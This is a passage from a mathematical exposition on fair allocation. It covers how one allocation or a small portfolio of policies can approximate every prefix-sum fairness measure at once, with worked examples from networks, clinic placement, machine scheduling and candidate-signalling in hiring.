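For any k, let j be the last selected position no greater than k. Then A_k is at most 2A_j. In the allocation selected at j, the j worst-off people average A_j each, so the k worst-off average at least that much, and their total is at least half of P*_k. If we selected s allocations, the average of those allocations gives the k worst-off a total of at least P*_k/(2s), for every k.

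Since A_k more than doubles between selections, s depends only on how far it can rise. Goel and colleagues call the ratio of its last value to its first the inhomogeneity of the problem,

I = P*_n/(n P*_1),

which is the largest possible mean divided by the largest possible minimum. They prove that the best α is at most 2 + 2 log₂ I, with the logarithm rounded down to a whole number. (If P*_1 is 0, convexity implies that some person can never get anything, and we can leave that person out.)

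For the ten-link network, I is 10/(11 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Its logarithm rounds down to 0, so the upper bound on α is 2, while the actual value is 1.45. With one long flow, I stays below 2 for any number of links, so the bound stays at 2.

### How good the logarithm is

Goel and colleagues test the bound on farmers who share one unit of water from an aqueduct. In their harsher case, the nearest farmer receives all the water sent to them, the second half of it, the third a third, and so on. The max-min allocation then has α = I, which is about half the number of farmers. Their formula for a single budget, described in the previous section, gives the best α:

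| Farmers | α of the max-min allocation | Bound from averaging | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | about 5,000 | 26 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 38 | 7.8 |

The bound is several times too high, but it grows at the right rate. Goel and colleagues show that α is at least (1 + ln I)/2 in this example, so no general bound can grow more slowly than the logarithm of I. With milder losses, where the farmers receive fractions 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 of the water sent to them, I is only about ln n. For a million farmers, I is 14.4 and the bound is 8.

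The bound of n is also nearly exact for some sets. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* constructs a family of examples, which for three people can take this form. A planner chooses among three options, or a lottery over them:

- (1, 1, 1)
- (0, 1,000, 1,000)
- (0, 0, 1,000,000)

The best prefix sums are 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and each option reaches only one of them. The other options add almost nothing to that sum, so the share of it that a lottery achieves is roughly the probability of the option that reaches it. The three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no more than 1/3, and no lottery can bring α below 2.99. With n people and n such options, α can come as close to n as we like. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound, because I grows exponentially with n here.

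### Lotteries and shared networks

Both bounds need convexity. Suppose a planner must choose between (1, 1) and (0, 100). The first option reaches only 2% of the largest total, so its α is 50. The second leaves someone with nothing, so no finite α works for it. Replacing 100 with ever larger numbers makes the best α grow without limit, even with only two people.

A lottery solves the problem, because tossing a coin gives expected amounts of (0.5, 50.5), whose prefix sums are each at least half of the best possible. The expected amounts that lotteries can achieve are exactly the weighted averages of the original options, so they form a convex set. A single toss still leaves the first person with an even chance of getting nothing, but a planner who can divide time can achieve the same averages without chance by using each option for half of every day.

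The logarithm of I can be large in a communication network, because some links may have millions of times the capacity of others. For multicommodity flow, in which many pairs of points exchange data over a network, Goel and Meyerson prove that the best α is at most a constant times log n, where n is now the number of points in the network. This bound does not depend on the link capacities.

A path crosses at most n links, so cutting one pair's flow by 1 unit makes room for at most n more units for the other pairs, and flows of very different sizes hardly compete for capacity. The proof groups the best prefix sums by size. For each group, it makes a copy of the network, removes the links that are too small to matter, and reduces the capacity of links that are larger than necessary. It then finds a good allocation for each copy and adds the allocations together. A link has its full capacity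 in only nine copies and rapidly shrinking capacities in the rest, so the combined flow exceeds the link's capacity by at most a constant factor. Scaling the flow down by that factor makes it feasible.

### Why burdens are harder

Averaging works for benefits because a mixture that is half a good allocation is worth at least half as much as that allocation, whatever the other half contains. Burdens have no such guarantee, because the other half can add an unlimited amount to the total.

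Goel and Meyerson show this with a facility location problem. Suppose villages A and B are 1 km apart and have 5,000 residents each, and one more person lives on a farm 100 km from both. A planner can open two clinics, and each person's burden is the distance to the nearest one.

| Clinics | Longest distance | Total distance | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A and the farm | 1 km | 5,000 km | 50 |
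| Villages A and B | 100 km | 100 km | 100 |

With n people and a farm √n km away, the best α is about half of √n. Goel and Meyerson put it at √n, but placing the clinics at A and the farm does better. They add that allowing fractions of facilities does not remove the problem. In our example, fractions are equivalent to a lottery over locations. The best lottery places a clinic at the farm with probability 0.8, so the expected distance is 20 km for the farmer and 0.4 km for each villager. Its α is still about 40 compared with the best lottery for each measure.

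The planner can keep α below a constant by building more facilities. Goel and Meyerson select a few solutions, as in the averaging proof, but open every facility in them instead of averaging the solutions. This can take up to about log n times as many facilities. In the example, a third clinic reduces everyone's distance to zero.

Other problems with burdens have much better guarantees. Suppose each job can run on only some of the machines but takes equally long on each of those. If the planner could split jobs between machines, an exactly best allocation would exist. Goel and Meyerson start from that allocation and round it so that each job goes to a single machine. Rounding adds at most one job's length to any machine's load, so the sum of the k largest loads grows by at most the total length of the k longest jobs. In any schedule, the machines that run those k jobs have a total load of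 at least that much. The sum of the k largest loads is therefore at most twice its smallest possible value, so α is at most 2.

This guarantee no longer holds if the machines run at different speeds. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) shows that the best α can then be of order √d, where d is the number of machines. Suppose there are 110 identical jobs, a fast machine that takes 1 hour for each, and 100 slow ones that take 10 hours. Giving 10 jobs to the fast machine and one to each slow machine keeps every load at 10 hours, but uses 1,010 machine-hours in total. Giving every job to the fast machine uses only 110 machine-hours, but raises the largest load to 110 hours. The best compromise gives the fast machine 55 jobs, which makes both the largest load and the total 5.5 times their smallest possible values.

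The conflict is mild again if we measure when jobs finish instead of how heavily machines are loaded. Gupta and colleagues prove that some schedule has an α of at most 4 for completion times. A doubling argument shows this. The schedule runs jobs in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, and each round follows a plan that would finish as many jobs as possible in that time. If any other schedule finishes k jobs by time T, the first round that lasts at least T hours brings the number of finished jobs to at least k. That round lasts less than 2T hours, and the rounds up to and including it take less than twice that long in total, so k jobs finish before 4T. The best plan for each round can be hard to compute, and the paper's efficient algorithm guarantees a factor of 8.

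### Choosing what to reveal

Recent work has tested these ideas on the hiring problem from the previous section, in which an intermediary controls information instead of resources. The intermediary might be the designer of an application form, who decides how finely it distinguishes between candidates. Economists call the study of such problems Bayesian persuasion.

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the qualities are independent, and the intermediary sends a separate signal about each candidate that depends only on that candidate's quality. The employer knows how the signals work and updates the probabilities correctly. If several candidates tie for the highest expected quality, the employer follows the intermediary's recommendation. As before, only the hired candidate gets any utility, equal to their quality. The intermediary may also choose the whole signalling scheme by lottery, so the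 feasible set is convex.

In their example with three candidates, candidates 1 and 2 each have quality 1 or 5 with equal probability, and candidate 3 always has quality 2. Without information, the employer expects qualities of 3, 3 and 2, so it never hires candidate 3.

The intermediary can help candidate 3 by describing the other two as either "outstanding" or "ordinary". A candidate of quality 1 is always ordinary. A candidate of quality 5 is outstanding with probability 2/3 and ordinary otherwise. The ordinary label then has probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and a candidate who receives it has an expected quality of

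(1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 5)/(2/3) = 2.

This ties with candidate 3, whom the employer hires whenever both others are ordinary. That happens with probability 4/9, so candidate 3's expected utility is 8/9. No separate signals can do better, because hiding high quality any more often would raise the expected quality of an ordinary candidate above 2.

| What the employer learns | Expected utilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Minimum | Total | Smallest α |
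|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50, 1.50, 0 | 0 | 3.00 | None |
| Everything | 1.88, 1.88, 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.25 | 1.78 |
| The designed signal | 1.39, 1.39, 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 1.16 |

Full disclosure always produces the largest total, because the employer then always hires the best candidate. But it can be very bad for someone who is reliably good but rarely the best. In the earlier example with one candidate of quality 2 and ten of quality 1 or 3, each additional uncertain candidate halves the first candidate's chance of being hired. Adding 20 of them raises the lower bound on full disclosure's α from 93 to over 34 million.

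In other cases, revealing nothing and revealing everything both fail, while a partial signal does well. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* gives such a construction, applied here to 101 candidates. One candidate has quality 1.9. Each of the others has quality 10 with probability 0.1 and quality 1 otherwise, so its expected quality is also 1.9. If the employer learns nothing and picks at random, the total is only 1.9. If the employer learns everything, the total is about 10, but the first candidate gets about 0.00005.

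Suppose instead that the intermediary recommends a candidate of quality 10 only one time in ten. With probability 0.63, at least one candidate is recommended, and the employer hires someone of quality 10. Otherwise the employer hires the first candidate, because the lack of a recommendation slightly lowers the expected quality of the rest. The total is 7.0 and the minimum is 0.063, more than three times the minimum without information. The total cannot exceed 10, so the k worst-off can never have more than 10k/101 in total, and α is at most about 1.56.

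### A guarantee that ignores the number of candidates

The averaging bounds are weak for this problem. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the best minimum can be exponentially smaller than the best total, and log I is then of the same order as the number of candidates. They prove a bound that depends only on V, the ratio of the highest possible quality to the lowest. For any small ε, an efficiently computable policy has an α of at most a constant times (log V)/ε.

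To construct this policy, they divide the range of qualities into narrow bands, with the top of each band 1 + ε times its bottom. About (log V)/ε bands cover the range. Under any policy, a candidate's utility is the sum of the contributions from each band their expected quality can fall in when the employer hires them. The new policy picks one band at random and sends signals that put each candidate's expected quality in that band as often as possible. In the three-candidate example, the ordinary label makes each candidate's expected quality 2 as often as possible.

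Picking one band at random divides every contribution by the number of bands, which is where the logarithm comes from. But it also makes many candidates look almost equally good, so the intermediary can choose freely among them. The signals then no longer depend on whom the employer hires, which leaves a flow problem of a kind that has an exactly best solution. Turning that solution into hiring decisions loses at most another factor of 2.

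Candidates in one band are only nearly tied, so the policy relies on an employer who will accept anyone whose expected quality is within a factor 1 + ε of the best. The best prefix sums in the comparison assume an employer who insists on the very best, which gives the policy some advantage. A hiring committee that awards grades may well accept near-ties, but one that ranks candidates by decimal scores would not. Choosing a smaller ε makes the assumption weaker, but it also increases the number of bands and weakens the guarantee.

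With V = 5 and ε = 0.1, there are 17 bands, so the argument guarantees only a factor of about 34. With three candidates, simple averaging already guarantees a factor of 3. The theorem is useful when there are many candidates whose qualities lie in a moderate range.

Banerjee and colleagues also show that α must depend on V, because in some cases no policy achieves an α of (log log V)/3. In their example, candidate i has quality i + 1 with probability 1/i and quality 1 otherwise, so everyone's expected quality is 2. For each k, some policy gives the k worst-off candidates a large total. To come within a factor α of all these totals at once, a policy needs hiring probabilities that add up to at least ln(1 + ln(n + 1))/(3α). They cannot add up to more than 1, so α must grow with n, and therefore with V, which is n + 1 here. The result holds even if the employer will hire anyone the intermediary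 suggests.

This lower bound grows extremely slowly. Since every α is at least 1, the bound of (log log V)/3 has no effect until V exceeds about 500 million. The theorem rules out a constant that works for every V, but a nearly perfect policy may still exist for realistic ranges of quality.

### Hiring or funding several people

In *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints*, Bai and colleagues extend the guarantee from hiring one person to dividing a resource under submodular caps. For example, an employer might limit the number of test engineers and security experts on a team, or an agency might cap research funding in each field. Each recipient's utility is their quality multiplied by the amount they receive. The guarantee is again a constant times (log V)/ε and does not depend on the number of recipients. The sampling algorithm from the previous section also works here.

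Multiplying by quality, like the farmers' leak, rescales different people's amounts differently, which usually destroys the structure that caps provide. But Bai and colleagues prove that when the agency knows all the qualities and maximizes total quality, the possible utility vectors still form a base polyhedron, with a new list of submodular caps.

Suppose an agency has 3 units of money and can give at most 2 to any project. Project A has quality 3, and projects B and C have quality 2. The agency gives A the full 2 units, for a utility of 6, and has 1 unit left to divide between B and C. Their utilities can be any two non-negative numbers that add to 2, so the new caps are 6 for A, 2 for B and C together, and 8 for everyone. The agency can choose only how to divide money among projects of equal quality, and their amounts all have the same multiplier.

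Averaging over the possible qualities preserves this structure, so among policies that reveal everything and differ only in how they break ties, one is exactly best under every canonical measure. Banerjee and colleagues had proved this for qualities of 0 or 1, and had come within a factor of 2 for other qualities. Bai and colleagues also apply the method of bands to policies that reveal less. In their model, the agency rounds each project's expected quality to a standard value for its band, then maximizes the total of the rounded values.

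The caps must be submodular. The example with amounts of 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 involves no hidden information, yet its α is close to the number of people. Having a best way to allocate money does not guarantee a small α for the utilities either. In another of the paper's examples, the agency must fund one of n pairs of projects. Every pair has the same total quality, divided differently between its two projects. Choosing a pair at random is exactly best for the amounts of money, but the best α for the utilities is close to n.

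### Keeping several policies

If no single policy is good enough, a planner can prepare a few and choose among them later. Gupta and colleagues study such sets of policies, called portfolios. A portfolio is α-approximate for a class of measures if, for every measure in the class, at least one of its policies comes within a factor α of the best value. The single policy we have been looking for is a portfolio with one member.

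The allocations selected in the averaging proof already form a portfolio. For every prefix sum, at least one of them reaches at least half of the best value. The logarithmic factor comes only from averaging them at the end, so a planner who can choose among them later stays within a factor of 2.

With several policies, however, good prefix sums no longer guarantee good results on other measures. In the ten-link network, the max-min allocation reaches P*_1 and the allocation with the largest total reaches every other P*_k, so a portfolio of the two is optimal for every prefix sum. But these allocations achieve only 68% and 0% of the best geometric mean, respectively. The previous section's proof that prefix sums are enough does not apply here because it relies on a single allocation that does well on every prefix sum.

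A portfolio's quality therefore depends on the class of measures used to judge it. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute portfolios for software that learns to make decisions affecting several groups. They use the generalized means with exponent at most 1, which rank allocations the same way as the Atkinson family. In the ten-link network, a portfolio of the Nash and max-min allocations achieves at least 79% of the best possible value on each of these means, while no single allocation can guarantee more than 69%.

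On the full class of canonical measures, the same portfolio does worse than the single compromise. One such measure is the smaller of the total and 60 times the minimum. Its best possible value is about 8.7. The Nash and max-min allocations each score about 5.5, or 63% of the best value, while the compromise scores 6.9, or 79%.

Portfolios help most with burdens, where averaging fails. In the example with one fast machine and 100 slow ones, no single schedule could achieve a factor below 5.5. If we keep both extreme schedules, then for every k, one of the two minimizes the sum of the k largest loads. The same is true of every ordered norm, the counterpart for burdens of an ordered weighted average. Gupta and colleagues prove that for d machines of any speeds, a number of schedules proportional to (log d)/ε is enough to come within a factor of 4 + ε of the optimum for every ordered norm.

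Some problems have no small portfolio. Gupta and colleagues construct sets for which the number of policies must grow almost as fast as a power of d, even if the planner accepts an approximation factor of order log d. They also show that a portfolio's guarantee can be better for sums of the k largest burdens than for ordered norms, by a factor that grows like a power of d.

Portfolios can also help when the facts are uncertain. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) treats each possible scenario as a separate objective. A planner who can keep several plans until the scenario is known, and then choose among them, gets a good result whatever the probabilities were.

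A portfolio of policies does not settle a dispute about fairness. Gupta and colleagues mention choosing organ transplant policies as a motivation, and a committee may find it easier to compare three policies than to agree on a value for inequality aversion. But someone still has to make the choice, and the guarantee applies only to the measure that person uses. If one airline judges schedules by total delay and another by the worst delay, they still have to agree on which schedule to fly, even when the portfolio contains an excellent one for each measure.

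They could draw a schedule at random, but then the averaging argument applies again. For benefits, a random draw from s policies gives expected amounts that keep at least 1/s of the portfolio's guarantee on every canonical measure. For burdens such as delays, no such bound holds, because one very bad schedule can greatly raise the average.
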